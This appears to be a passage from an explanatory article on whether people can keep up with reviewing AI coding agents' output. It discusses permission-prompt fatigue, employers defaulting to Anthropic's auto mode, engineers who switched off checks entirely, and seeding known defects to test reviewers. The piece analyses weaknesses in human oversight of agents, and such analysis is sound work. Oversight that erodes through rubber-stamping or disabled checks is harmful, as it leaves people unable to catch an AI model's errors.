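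The comparison is rough, because agents may save their work in smaller pieces and automated tests can do some of the reviewing. But by the study's own estimate, even an employee in a non-technical job would need half the working day to read everything their agents produced.

Users also feel pressure when an agent is waiting, because they can see that an unanswered prompt delays the work but usually can't see the benefit of reading it carefully. They have the same choice as the supermarket employee with a dozen self-service machines. They can approve faster, switch to auto-approve or let the agents sit idle, and only letting them sit idle protects the quality of the review.

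Employers often decide for their staff whether to use auto mode. According to Anthropic, Garner Health, a US company, made it the default for all 550 of its employees. Another customer, Gusto, adopted it because engineers tired of permission prompts were switching off the checks entirely. The change probably reduced Gusto's risk, since the realistic alternative was no review at all, but it could increase the risk for a team that had been reading its prompts.

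Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. It does not report how long colleagues spent reviewing the additional requests or how many defects those reviewers missed. Teams that were already more productive may also have adopted the mode sooner. A company that wants to know whether its reviewers are keeping up could add a few known defects to the changes they review and count how many they catch.
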